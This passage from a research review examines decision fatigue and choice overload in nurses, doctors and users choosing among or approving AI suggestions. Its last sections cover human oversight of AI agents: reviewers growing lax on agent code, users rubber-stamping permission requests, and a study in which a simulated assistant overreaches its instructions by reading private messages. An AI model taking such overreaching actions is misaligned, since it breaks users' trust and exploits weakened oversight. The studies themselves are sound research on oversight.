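| End of morning shift against start of afternoon shift | Odds of giving the usual rating | +7% | −6% to +20% |
| Before a break against after it | Urgency rating (d) | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Before a break against after it | Odds of giving the usual rating | −9% | −23% to +6% |

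All four estimates are small, and those for breaks are in the opposite direction from the one predicted. Andersson and colleagues report that in every test the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

That figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence, at least for urgency in the overlapping shifts. It depends on how large an effect one expects if decision fatigue is real. The team's analysis assumed differences with a standard deviation of 10 points, although the urgency scale only runs from 0 to 4. Giving weight to so many impossible differences makes the decision fatigue hypothesis likely to fit the data poorly. If we instead expect effects with a standard deviation of d = 0.2, the size the team had planned to detect, the same result favours decision fatigue by about 1.4 to 1, which is hardly evidence either way.

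The intervals are more informative because they rule out an effect of 0.2 on urgency, though they don't rule out one of 0.1 at the end of a shift. An effect that size would mean that a tired nurse rates about one call in seven a level higher than a fresh nurse would. That might matter to a health service, but it is far smaller than the drop in favorable rulings in the parole study.

The Scottish and Swedish results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Neither study found a clear effect of work done since the start of the shift, so the disagreement is about breaks. The Swedish test of breaks is also fairly weak. If a nurse takes seven calls between breaks, the last five are on average only two calls further from the previous break than the first five. At the Scottish rate, two calls would produce a d of roughly 0.06. The Swedish interval for urgency ends at 0.02, so a small conflict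 remains.

Allan and Mona Maier reviewed the Swedish team's plan before the team had the new data, according to the peer reviews that Andersson and colleagues published. They worried that the supposedly fresh nurses might already be hours into their shift, and that gaps in calls might be paperwork rather than breaks. The team's answer about the shifts reassured them. At the reviewers' suggestion, the team also stopped counting gaps of more than 40 minutes as breaks. Shorter gaps could still have been paperwork, which would make the difference between calls before and after a break harder to detect.

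### Other studies of health workers

The broadest summary of the medical evidence is a 2025 review by Maier, Allan and colleagues. They searched 14,740 records and found 82 relevant publications: 72 quantitative studies, eight expert discussions, one qualitative study and one earlier review. About 45% of the quantitative tests found significant decision fatigue, in areas including diagnosis, test ordering and prescribing.

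If decision fatigue did not exist and researchers had reported every test, only about 5% of the tests would have been significant, so chance alone can't explain the 45% that were. But a significant result may have a cause other than decision fatigue. The rise in urgency ratings during the Swedish day would easily be significant in an ordinary test, and researchers who used the time of day to measure tiredness would have counted it as support for decision fatigue. The 55% of tests that were not significant are just as hard to interpret, because a small study can miss a real effect.

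Researchers have also been flexible about what counts as support. The findings that Andersson and colleagues list as consistent with decision fatigue include doctors prescribing more opioids later in the working day and fewer painkillers on night shifts. Both may be true, and there may be a good reason for the difference. But, as with the length of nurses' calls, a study tests decision fatigue only weakly if researchers would accept either result as support.

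Two members of the Swedish team had reported a large effect in an earlier study of orthopaedic surgeons. The share of patients scheduled for an operation fell from about 40% for the first patient of a half-day shift to about 20% for the last. The team assumed that published effects like this one were too large, so they designed the nurse study to detect an effect half that size, but they found nothing close to it.

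### Busy now or worn down by earlier decisions

A doctor late in a shift may be tired from earlier decisions, but may also have more patients to keep in mind at once. The two are easy to confuse because a doctor starts a shift with no patients, so the number of current patients and the number of decisions made rise together at first.

Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking versus Doing*, measured doctors' current workload separately from their work earlier in the shift, using 76,001 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. They used what the triage nurse recorded, before a doctor was involved, to predict how much work each patient would need. A doctor's current workload was the sum of these predictions for all the other patients the doctor had dealt with in the past 90 minutes.

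Doctors mostly took the next patient in the queue, and patients arrived unpredictably, so workload at any moment varied roughly at random. The researchers compared each doctor across shifts, at the same point in each, and adjusted for work done earlier in the shift. The results therefore reflect how busy doctors were, rather than how many decisions they had already made. They don't reflect choice overload either, because doctors had the same tests to choose from however busy they were.

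Doctors ordered 9% more diagnostic tests at a time in the busiest fifth of cases than in the quietest fifth. Orders for the 25 most common tests rose by nearly a fifth, while orders for rarer, more specific tests fell by about a sixth. The number of medication orders did not change. Handel and colleagues conclude that busy doctors replace thinking with testing. With more time, a doctor might work out which unusual test a patient needs instead of ordering the standard set.

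The same doctor was also 28% more likely to admit a similar patient to hospital when the workload was in its top tenth than in its bottom tenth. The extra patients were healthier than those usually admitted, and readmissions within 30 days did not change, which suggests that many of the extra patients could have gone home.

This figure is less reliable than the figures for tests, because it uses the doctor's highest workload during the patient's whole visit. A longer visit gives the workload more time to reach a high peak, and patients who are admitted to hospital may stay longest in the emergency department.

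Busy doctors rely on routine tests and make cautious decisions, which are both supposed signs of decision fatigue, so a researcher who only counted the patients seen since the start of the shift would have trouble telling busy doctors from tired ones. A break might help a tired doctor, but a busy one needs fewer patients at once. Handel and colleagues calculate that assigning patients according to doctors' workload would reduce both tests and admissions without adding doctors.

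### What a convincing field test needs

Most of these problems come from the order of cases and the timing of breaks, which an organisation could control. Suppose a computer shuffles a parole board's cases every morning and randomly decides whether the board will break after seven cases or fourteen. The eighth case then comes right after a break on some days and after seven straight rulings on others. Lawyers can't put their best clients first. Judges can't push a long case past the break, because the break comes after a set number of cases rather than at a set time.

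This would show whether breaks matter, but not whether the decisions themselves tire people. To test that, the advice line could ask half of its nurses to spend the first three hours of a shift on calls and the other half to spend them on paperwork. Both groups would then take calls from the same queue. If the first group did worse, the difference would come from the earlier calls rather than from three hours at work. The two groups would also need to be equally busy while taking these calls, since the emergency department study shows how much that can matter.

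The test also needs a way to measure whether decisions were correct, which is the hardest part. A parole board can find out whether the prisoners it released went on to commit crimes, but not whether those it kept in prison would have. A rested panel could rejudge a sample of the cases without knowing the original ruling or when the board made it. If the board disagreed with the panel more often when it was tired, its decisions at those times would at least be less reliable.

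*An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings, in which financial analysts made less accurate forecasts when they had already issued several that day. Because each forecast can be checked against the company's reported results, this is some of the better evidence that decisions get worse and not just more cautious. But analysts can choose which company to start with, and if they leave the less important ones until last, they may put less work into those forecasts even when they aren't tired.

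A good test would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in favourable rulings from 36% to 31%, researchers would need about 1,400 rulings from just after a break and another 1,400 from just before one. The parole study covered 1,112 rulings in total.

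## Choosing among several AI suggestions shown together

People who ask an AI system for suggestions often get several at once, such as four images or ten hotels, and then pick one. These suggestions differ from jars on a shop shelf in ways that could make choice overload more or less likely.

The system has already filtered the options, so someone who asks a chatbot for quiet hotels near the station doesn't have to read about the noisy ones. This should ease overload. But good filtering can leave several attractive hotels and no obvious winner, and large sets tend to do more harm then.

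Suggestions are also often similar. According to *What AI Recommends and Why*, from the advertising industry body ARF, chatbots tend to recommend narrow, repetitive sets of familiar brands. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared AI agents with 348 people choosing films, books and podcasts, and found the agents' choices less distinctive and less varied. When options are similar, a poor pick matters less, but the options are harder to tell apart and a longer list is less useful. In the earlier pasta sauce example, the best of 24 jars was 0.68 standard deviations better than the best of six. If the jars varied half as much, the gain would fall to 0.34, but reading the labels would take as long.

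A user who dislikes all ten suggested hotels can easily ask for ten more. This helps satisficers, who will seldom run out of options before finding one that is good enough, but it probably makes things worse for maximisers, because they can always check another list.

The quality of AI suggestions is uncertain. A chatbot may get a hotel's location wrong, and code that looks right may fail. As with sauces with unreliable labels, a longer list is more likely to contain a convincing mistake, which should worsen overload.

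*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to avoid offering too many options, list the most likely ones first and point out how similar ones differ. It recommends short lists on the grounds that people must evaluate every option. But satisficers, who accept the first option that is good enough, don't have to, and putting the most likely suggestion first should help them stop early.

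### Sixty recommendations from ChatGPT

The earliest experiments seemed to show that people welcome very long lists from AI. *Decisions with ChatGPT* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, run in February and March 2023 with 1,481 American adults in total. In two of them, people imagined asking ChatGPT for the most popular songs and then saw a screenshot of its answer. They were more satisfied on average with a list of 60 songs than with a list of three (5.17 versus 4.74 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.27), and said they were more likely to buy a song from the longer list.

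In another study, people rated how strongly they intended to visit places in Kyoto recommended by either ChatGPT or a friend who knew the city. The table shows their ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Source | 3 places | 20 places | 70 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.84 | 5.05 | 5.28 |
| Friend | 5.64 | 5.80 | 5.24 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that choice overload occurred with the friend's recommendations but not with ChatGPT's. Yet the friend's list of 70 and ChatGPT's list of 70 did about equally well. The main difference was that ChatGPT's short lists were less persuasive than the friend's.

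The gains from longer lists also came from comparisons with only three options. When the team compared 10 places with 60, the longer ChatGPT list was no more satisfying (5.00 for 10 places and 4.96 for 60). Satisfaction with an online travel agency's list fell from 5.13 to 4.04, so the source seemed to matter.

In the last study, people chose whom to ask. Only 28 of the 251 participants (11%) chose ChatGPT, while 75% chose the friend, although the paper's summary reports a general preference for ChatGPT. People who wanted 50 places chose ChatGPT more often (15%) than those who wanted five (7%).

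Participants in these studies rated how a list looked and what they might do with it, but they didn't have to pick a song or plan a trip. A list can look impressive without being easy to choose from. People who saw 60 songs even rated the number as somewhat too high, at 5.41 on a scale where 4 meant optimal. The studies therefore provide little evidence about choice overload, which would arise when people tried to choose one song.

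### Recommendations in online shops

*The choice overload effect in online recommender systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that recorded real purchases on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. The participants were 1.6 million shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but had not bought it within five minutes. An automatic message then showed them that product, either alone or followed by one, two or three similar ones that an algorithm had picked.

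Online purchases were highest when shoppers saw two products and fell when they saw three or four. As much as 64% of the drop came from fewer people clicking on any product, so most of the loss occurred before shoppers had looked at the options in detail. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* adds that the drop was larger for expensive products and on working days, and smaller for clothing than for beauty products, electronics and food.

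This experiment is some of the best evidence for choice overload because it was huge, randomised and based on real spending. If the longer messages added products to the same first two, the result also breaks the regularity rule. But three products can hardly exceed anyone's working memory. Long and colleagues suggest that shoppers expected to regret a wrong choice and so avoided choosing. Alternatively, someone who has asked about one kettle may see a message with four kettles as an advertisement and ignore it.

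In either case, two is unlikely to be the right number of suggestions for someone who has asked for them. The measure also reflects the seller's interests, since a shopper who decides not to buy a kettle may be no worse off.

Another field experiment, with 23,165 shoppers at two online retailers, tested whether recommender systems cause overload by showing too many attractive products. The researcher changed the algorithm so that a few highly appealing products came first and less appealing ones followed. If a long run of attractive products overloads people, the new list should have made choosing easier. The new list showed no sign of doing harm, but a follow-up analysis suggested that the two lists worked about equally well for the process of choosing. The experiment varied how attractive the options were, not how many there were, so it doesn't contradict the Alibaba result, but it does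 make the worry about well-filtered lists less pressing.

### How long the list should be

The best length for a list of suggestions depends partly on how much the user has told the system. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between the effort of describing what one wants and the effort of looking through suggestions.

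Suppose a shopper cares about four features of a pair of shoes, and each feature has three levels, such as a low, medium or high price. If the shopper describes all four, the assistant needs to suggest only one pair. Each feature the shopper leaves out triples the number of pairs needed to cover every combination. The table assumes that describing a feature takes ten seconds and reading a suggestion takes three seconds.

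| Features described | Suggestions needed | Seconds describing | Seconds reading | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 9 | 39 |
| 2 | 9 | 20 | 27 | 47 |
| 1 | 27 | 10 | 81 | 91 |
| 0 | 81 | 0 | 243 | 243 |

This shopper does best by describing three features and reading three suggestions. Someone who struggles to put preferences into words, and needs 30 seconds to describe each feature, would do best with nine suggestions.

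The full model allows for partial matches. A perfect match is worth 1, and a product picked at random is worth 0 on average. Let $d$ be the number of features, $n$ the number of suggestions, $a = (\ln n)/d$ the amount of searching per feature, and $b$ the amount of information per feature in the user's request. With many features, and an assistant that gives the request exactly the right weight, the user's payoff simplifies to roughly

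$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-2(a+b)}} \;-\; c_s a \;-\; c_c b$$

where $c_s$ is the cost of searching and $c_c$ the cost of describing. The quality of the match depends only on the sum of $a$ and $b$, so the user should rely entirely on whichever is cheaper. If describing is cheaper, the user should write a careful request and take a single suggestion. If searching is cheaper, the user should say nothing and go through a long list.

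Dong and colleagues think a chatbot with no special tuning would instead draw suggestions at random from what it estimates the user might want. In that case, the user often does best to describe only part of what they want and get several suggestions. If describing it takes enough effort, the user should just browse, as window shoppers do. But a long research report takes so much effort to read that the user should ask for only one and word the request carefully.

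The model is less useful for deciding exactly how many suggestions to show. For a product with 15 features, the paper recommends 15 suggestions, but its own figures give about nine ($n = e^{0.15 \times 15}$). The model also assumes that search effort grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from six suggestions to 24 raises it by only 77%, although there are four times as many to read. In the shoe example, reading time grows in proportion to the list's length, which favours shorter lists.

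The most important assumption for choice overload is that users always recognise the best suggestion. If they do, a longer list can waste their time but never lead them to a worse pick. The assumption is doubtful when the quality of suggestions is hard to judge.

### Choosing among generated designs

Drone designs are a good test, because a simulator can calculate which one performs best. Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, gave 156 students three tasks, such as choosing a drone to monitor wildfires. Most were on an engineering course, and 29 were drone hobbyists. They knew that AI had generated the designs. One task offered two designs, another eight and the third 16. The students did each task with three-dimensional pictures, with performance data, and with both.

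Designers picked the best design less often from eight or 16 options than from two, and Xu and colleagues conclude that having many options weakens designers' judgement. But some decline was inevitable, because a guess is right half the time with two designs and only about 6% of the time with 16.

Guessing doesn't explain the whole decline, though. The published figures imply that with performance data alone, 97% of people chose the better of two designs, about 30 times as many as chose the worse one. If people had also chosen the best of 16 designs 30 times as often as each of the others, 67% would have picked it, but only about 42% did. However, each number of designs came with a different task, and the best of 16 usually has closer rivals than the best of two. The researchers acknowledge that they did not set out to test the effect of the number of options.

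The format had a far clearer effect. In the task with two designs, only about 11% of students chose the better one when they saw pictures alone, far below the 50% expected by chance. With both pictures and data, about 65% did. The better drone looked odd, and students preferred symmetrical designs even when another design had better numbers. Some may have had good reasons that the simulator didn't account for, such as easier repairs. Still, this evidence suggests that hiding the pictures at first might improve choices more than shortening the list.

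People may also be drawn to the middle of the range they see. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations* (Chen and Jiao, 2026), 50 people chose their favorite poster from grids of eight. Some grids ranged from very sparse posters to very crowded ones, and others contained only similar posters. Two mid-range posters in each grid counted as central. People chose one of these 56% of the time in the varied grids and 34% of the time in the similar ones, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

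The preference for middling posters looks stronger in varied grids than in similar ones, but by less than the published percentages suggest. The similar grids contained two further middling posters that Chen and Jiao did not count as central. If those were as popular as the two they did count, a middling poster in a similar grid was about 2.1 times as popular as each of the others, rather than 1.5 times. In the varied grids, a middling poster was 3.8 times as popular.

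Chen and Jiao think viewers automatically form an impression of the average poster and lean towards it. People might also dislike posters that are nearly empty or very crowded. The researchers made the posters by hand to control how much the designs varied, so the effect may differ with real AI images. If the effect holds for those too, asking an image generator for more varied pictures may not make people's choices much more varied.

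### When one suggestion is too few

Several suggestions can also reveal how much the answer depends on the system's assumptions, which a single suggestion hides. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an AI agent for the price of aquarium tickets for a class. The agent assumes that all the children live in the state and qualify for the residents' discount, but the teacher discovers at the entrance that some must pay more. A list showing the price with and without the discount would have exposed the assumption.

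The team tested this idea with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each considered two questions, one about whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and one about fights between capuchin monkeys. For each question, reasonable analyses of the same data gave conflicting answers. Participants saw a single analysis by an AI agent for one question and either three or nine for the other.

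Seeing several analyses together made people rely less on an extreme result. The weight they gave it fell by about 0.28 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the result) to 1 (adopting it completely). Their final estimates also tended to be closer to the middle of the possible results. They spent over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding, but two-thirds still preferred the display with several analyses.

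When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed participants a single analysis, they deliberately chose one of the most extreme, so an agent that reported a typical result would have misled people less. But users can't tell from one result whether it is typical, and few participants thought of specific alternatives by themselves. Showing nine analyses instead of three made only small and uncertain differences, so a few well-chosen alternatives may be enough.

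Doctors also seem to benefit from a second suggestion. In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians* (2025), Altinger, Maher and colleagues gave 402 American physicians two written cases. In one, a patient with back pain wanted more of an opioid painkiller, and an alert suggested an anti-inflammatory drug instead. In the other, the physician could refer a patient with hip pain to a surgeon, or make the referral and also try a new anti-inflammatory. The case descriptions do not present the suggestions as AI output.

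In one trial, physicians chose an alternative to the current plan in 62% of decisions when they saw two or more alternatives, and in 44% when they saw one. Because the researchers wrote the cases so that keeping the current plan was also reasonable, the trial measured willingness to change the plan, not the quality of the decision. RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making?* (2025) nevertheless describes the result as choosing "a better option".

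The hip case was an updated version of one used in a 1995 experiment by Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir, a classic example of choice overload. In that experiment, 47% of physicians chose an alternative when they had one, but only 28% did when they had two. The new trial found the opposite, with the share rising from 58% to 68%.

Some of the rise could come from physicians who answered carelessly, since a person picking at random is more likely to choose an alternative when there are more of them. But in the opioid case, the share who chose an alternative rose from 31% with one alternative to 55% with two, a larger increase than random guessing would produce (50% to 67%).

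More troubling, 58% of the physicians who saw one alternative were women, compared with 41% of the others. Random assignment would produce a gap that large less than once in 1,000 trials. Removing 49 responses for poor quality may have caused the imbalance, and the groups could also differ in ways that affect prescribing.

In the opioid case, 55% of physicians chose an alternative when they had two, 59% when they had three and 55% when they had four. Each group had fewer than 70 physicians, so the true shares for two and four alternatives could differ by as much as 17 percentage points in either direction. The trial is reasonable evidence that one alternative was too few, but a hospital can't use it to set an upper limit.

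## Judging AI suggestions one after another

Many people who work with AI see its suggestions one at a time. A programmer checks a change that an AI agent has made to some code, accepts or rejects it, and goes on to the next. Each decision has only two options, so the concern is decision fatigue rather than choice overload. The programmer may judge the fiftieth change less well than the first.

A review could go wrong at any step. Someone with a long queue may read only the title of each change, and someone who has seen forty similar changes may no longer take in the next one (habituation). A tired reviewer may not open the file and run the code, because that takes effort, and a reviewer who has learned that the agent is usually right may skip this check too. A tired reviewer might also give whichever answer is easier, which is probably yes if the screen has a large "approve" button. Reviewers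 then often move on to the next change without ever learning how the last one turned out.

### Seven months of code review

AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin submit changes to public software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews of these submissions by 400 people, who had each reviewed at least ten changes. The reviews date from January to July 2025, when coding agents were much weaker than they are now.

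The researchers put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths. Reviewers approved the agents' changes in 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth and 42.4% in the last. Their comments on the code also fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

Approval rose gradually, so comparing the start with the end gives the largest increase. Between the first and second halves of people's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving. When reviewers didn't approve, they usually only commented, which they did in more than half of all reviews. They formally asked for changes in 11.2% of reviews at the start and 5.6% at the end.

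Growing leniency toward all code is a poor explanation for the reviewers' rising approval of agents' changes. For comparison, Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' changes and 37.8% of the human ones. By June, approval of human changes had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below approval of the agents' changes. However, the comparison tracks the whole pool of reviewers month by month rather than individuals, and programmers may have given agents their easier jobs and kept the harder ones, which would lower approval of human code.

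The study has no measure of whether the code was any good. The main agents all received updates during 2025, so reviewers may have approved more changes because more of them deserved it. Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of how much improvement this would take. Imagine a reviewer with a d′ of 1.37, like the hypothetical claims reviewer in the morning, who always uses the threshold that gives the most correct verdicts. If 34% of changes are sound, this reviewer approves 28% of all changes. If 45% are sound, the reviewer approves 42%. An improvement of 11 points in the agents' code could therefore have produced the whole rise without anyone becoming careless. (The calculation treats every review as a yes or a no, which the real ones weren't.)

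Yu and colleagues think habituation fits better because the number of comments fell, whereas reviewers who trusted the agents for good reasons would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But people comment mostly on things they want changed. If approvals came with no comments, the shift in verdicts alone would have cut the number of comments by 20%. The actual effect would be smaller, since reviewers sometimes comment on code they approve, but better code would also have given them less to comment on.

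Workload may also have played a part. The median time between a change's submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which the researchers attribute partly to a growing backlog. They also report that approval was more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the calendar date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, and half of them had done 17 reviews or fewer, so the two are hard to separate.

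Decision fatigue is the least likely explanation. Someone who does 17 reviews over several weeks or months has nights and weekends in between, and tiredness from deciding should fade with rest. The reviewers may well have tired during a long afternoon, but comparing early months with later ones can't detect that.

In a follow-up that September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs of carelessness in the wording of 10,104 comments from the same reviews. They measured how varied the vocabulary was, how much information the words carried, how often comments referred to specific pieces of code and how often they suggested an action. None of the four measures declined steadily with experience, and comments stayed at about 17.5 words. Reviewers were writing fewer comments, but the ones they wrote had no less substance, which one would not expect from people who had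 stopped reading.

A more sensitive method, which turns each comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning, did detect that individual reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones more than chance would predict. But the comments didn't all change in the same direction, and they may have changed only because the later code was about different things. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in language, so watching the wording of comments would give a manager little early warning. On human-written code, the first paper reports a decline in approval, while the follow-up reports no clear trend. Either result is evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient toward all code.

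### Requests for permission

An AI agent that can run commands or delete files often has to ask permission first. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% approved requests by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all rather similar and "after that, I stopped caring".

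Yet people were still careful with some requests. When the agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges, 76.6% looked more closely, and 63.6% did so when a request was unexpected. Some interviewees relaxed because they had confined the agent to an environment where it could do little damage. This looks more like saving attention for the requests that matter than like exhaustion.

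Another interview study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), supports this reading. Its participants checked AI output less when the stakes were low, when they were short of time or when the task bored them, and several had consciously decided to do so. But others reported cutting back without noticing at the time, so they were almost certainly not rationing their attention on purpose.

Both studies depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Salerno and colleagues also found many of their respondents through professional contacts and social media, where people with strong views about AI agents may be more likely to answer. Salerno and colleagues cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

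### "Brain fry"

The most widely reported evidence that AI tires people out comes from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey of 1,488 US workers. BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* says that using AI tools too much, or constantly monitoring them, can increase errors and "decision overload". Workers with brain fry reported 33% more decision fatigue and 39% more major errors than other workers, according to Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing Brain Fry Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026).

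Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* reports that 14% of AI users said yes when asked if they had ever had "mental fatigue that results from excessive use" or oversight of AI tools. Anyone who says yes has already accepted that AI caused the fatigue, so the survey can't test whether it did. Someone who had this fatigue for only one afternoon could also say yes. People worn out for another reason, such as a new baby, would probably also report more decision fatigue and more mistakes.

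Fortune (2026) also reports that workers felt more productive with up to three AI tools and much less productive with four or more. These ratings are also self-reported, and people who need four tools may already have more chaotic jobs. The survey is a reason to investigate the problem, but it doesn't show how often tired people accept bad suggestions. BCG also advises companies on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in such problems.

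### Early and late in a session

To find out whether people judge the fortieth suggestion less well than the first, researchers need to show the same suggestion early to some people and late to others. The experiments that come close to this are short. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people played three negotiation games with help from AI, and the researchers varied the order of the games. Average scores were 0.56 in the first game people played, 0.56 in the second and 0.61 in the third. These differences were not significant, but three games are probably too few to tire people.

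In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered experiment on 455 people. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to get, and could change each answer after seeing advice from an AI. The AI advised some people on every decision, but gave the others no advice on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two decisions, it always recommended a good option that the person had not picked.

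Among the 115 people who rated their financial skills highest, those who had received constant advice accepted 38.2% of these last recommendations, while those who had received advice only some of the time accepted 53.3%. The difference was slightly reversed for everyone else, at 73.4% with constant advice and 68.1% with occasional advice. The researchers also found that when advice was constant, the confident group accepted less of it as the session went on. They attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing the AI's advice against one's own judgment.

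Irritation would explain the result about as well. Midway through the session, the AI that always advised twice told people to switch to the other good option, even if theirs was just as good. Someone who knows about money might reasonably stop listening. The other group had also read beforehand that their AI would speak only when it judged its input beneficial, which makes its advice sound more valuable.

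People in the finance experiment became less willing to accept AI suggestions, while the code reviewers became more willing. In the finance experiment, each person's own answer was already filled in, so the easiest thing was to leave it alone. If repeated judging does wear people down, it may push them towards whichever answer takes the least effort, which depends on how the screen is designed.

The experiment only partly separates the effect of a decision's position from the effect of its content. People saw the first six decisions in random order, but the last two always came from a separate set. Eight decisions in about 15 minutes is also a light load compared with a nurse's shift on the advice line.

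Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, believe they saw a kind of fatigue develop within minutes. They asked 362 people to choose a live event in or around New York from a catalogue of about 4,000. Some searched with ordinary menus and filters, some chatted with an AI, and some could do both. One in 20 stood to win a ticket or money, which gave participants a reason to choose well.

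People with only the chat spent 37% of their session writing requests and waiting for replies, compared with 3% for people with only filters. The chat-only group was also more likely to pick one of the first ten events on the list (62.8% against 49.0%). Allu and Kagan call this "prompting fatigue", meaning that the effort of asking leaves people with less patience for examining the answers. It isn't decision fatigue in the strict sense, because the effort goes into writing and waiting rather than into earlier decisions.

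The average chat session lasted 3.6 minutes, which leaves little time to get tired. A simpler explanation is that the chat listed the closest matches to a request first, whereas the filters listed events by date, so picking from the top made more sense in the chat. Allu and Kagan accept that they can't distinguish a tired user from one who sensibly stops looking. It is also unclear how much worse people chose with the chat. Chat-only users valued their chosen event at $24.97 on average, compared with $27.93 for people who had only the filters, but that difference could be due to chance. Only the difference from people who had both tools ($30.44) was significant.

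### Writing down a reason

If people accept suggestions without thinking, making them explain each verdict might help. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested this in *Think Before You Accept* (2026), with students in a data science course at a US university. The students wrote a short research proposal, and an AI model then suggested eight changes to it. The researchers had told the model to make four of the changes sound and four flawed. One flawed suggestion cited an invented or misapplied theory with made-up references, and another drew an illogical conclusion from the possible results.

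In the main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and about half also had to write a brief reason each time. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| | Verdict only | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.63 | −0.43 |
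| Correct verdicts | 58% | 73% |

The two values of d′ come from

$$z(0.81) - z(0.65) = 0.88 - 0.39 = 0.49$$

$$z(0.86) - z(0.41) = 1.08 - (-0.23) = 1.31$$

Students who gave reasons became much better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and somewhat stricter. They accepted fewer flawed suggestions, and this drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. They also accepted slightly more sound suggestions, but that increase could be chance.

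Part of the improvement came from students who would otherwise have accepted everything. When students didn't have to give reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 16% when they did. Among the other students, acceptance of flawed suggestions works out at about 49% without reasons and 30% with them, so they also seem to have chosen better when they had to give reasons.

The reasons often had little substance. Students justified accepting flawed suggestions with phrases like "worth adding", and some wrote "Not really necessary" for every flawed suggestion they rejected. Giving reasons may have helped more by slowing students down than by making them compose an argument. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time spent on the verdicts was 297 seconds with reasons and 121 without, a difference of about 22 seconds per suggestion.

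This is good evidence for a remedy against uncritical acceptance, but not about fatigue. Students saw all eight suggestions at once, in the same order, and the flawed ones came slightly later on average. Nobody could therefore separate a loss of concentration towards the end of the list from the difference in quality. The remedy suits suggestions with a flaw that people can find, but in the poster experiment that Schwartz described, students who wrote down reasons for their tastes ended up less happy with what they chose.

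### Fewer requests, breaks and rotation

The obvious remedy for too many requests is to send fewer. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond the assistant's instructions. One group was asked to approve every action. Another group saw only ten, because an AI model had screened the actions first, and those ten included all seven that overreached.

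People blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions when they received 18 requests and 53.9% when they received a screened set of ten. The small difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign that fewer requests made people more careful. This is rather discouraging, because seven of the ten screened requests deserved a refusal.

Members of the remaining group wrote their own rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "never" or "ask", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The rules cut the number of requests to about 11, but people approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they had asked to see, and blocked only about 40% of all overreaching actions. Perhaps writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. Yan put some late recruits straight into this group, so the assignment wasn't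 fully random.

Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from fewer requests at the end of a long day. The finance experiment gives a little support for sending fewer requests, but only among people confident in their own judgement. Their acceptance of advice changed, but their ability to spot bad advice did not.

The evidence that breaks help is stronger in other kinds of work, such as Mackworth's clock-watching task, although the results of the Scottish and Swedish nurse studies conflict. A break should help someone judging AI suggestions if the problem is tiredness rather than misplaced trust, but any backlog may grow in the meantime.

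Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that no one reviews too large a share of an agent's code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotation, along with training people to recognise signs of fatigue and deliberately making quick approval harder. Neither paper tests rotation. Rotation would bring in reviewers who haven't yet got used to the agent but who also know less about the project. If experienced reviewers approve more because they have correctly learned what the agent does well, rotation would lose the benefit of that knowledge.

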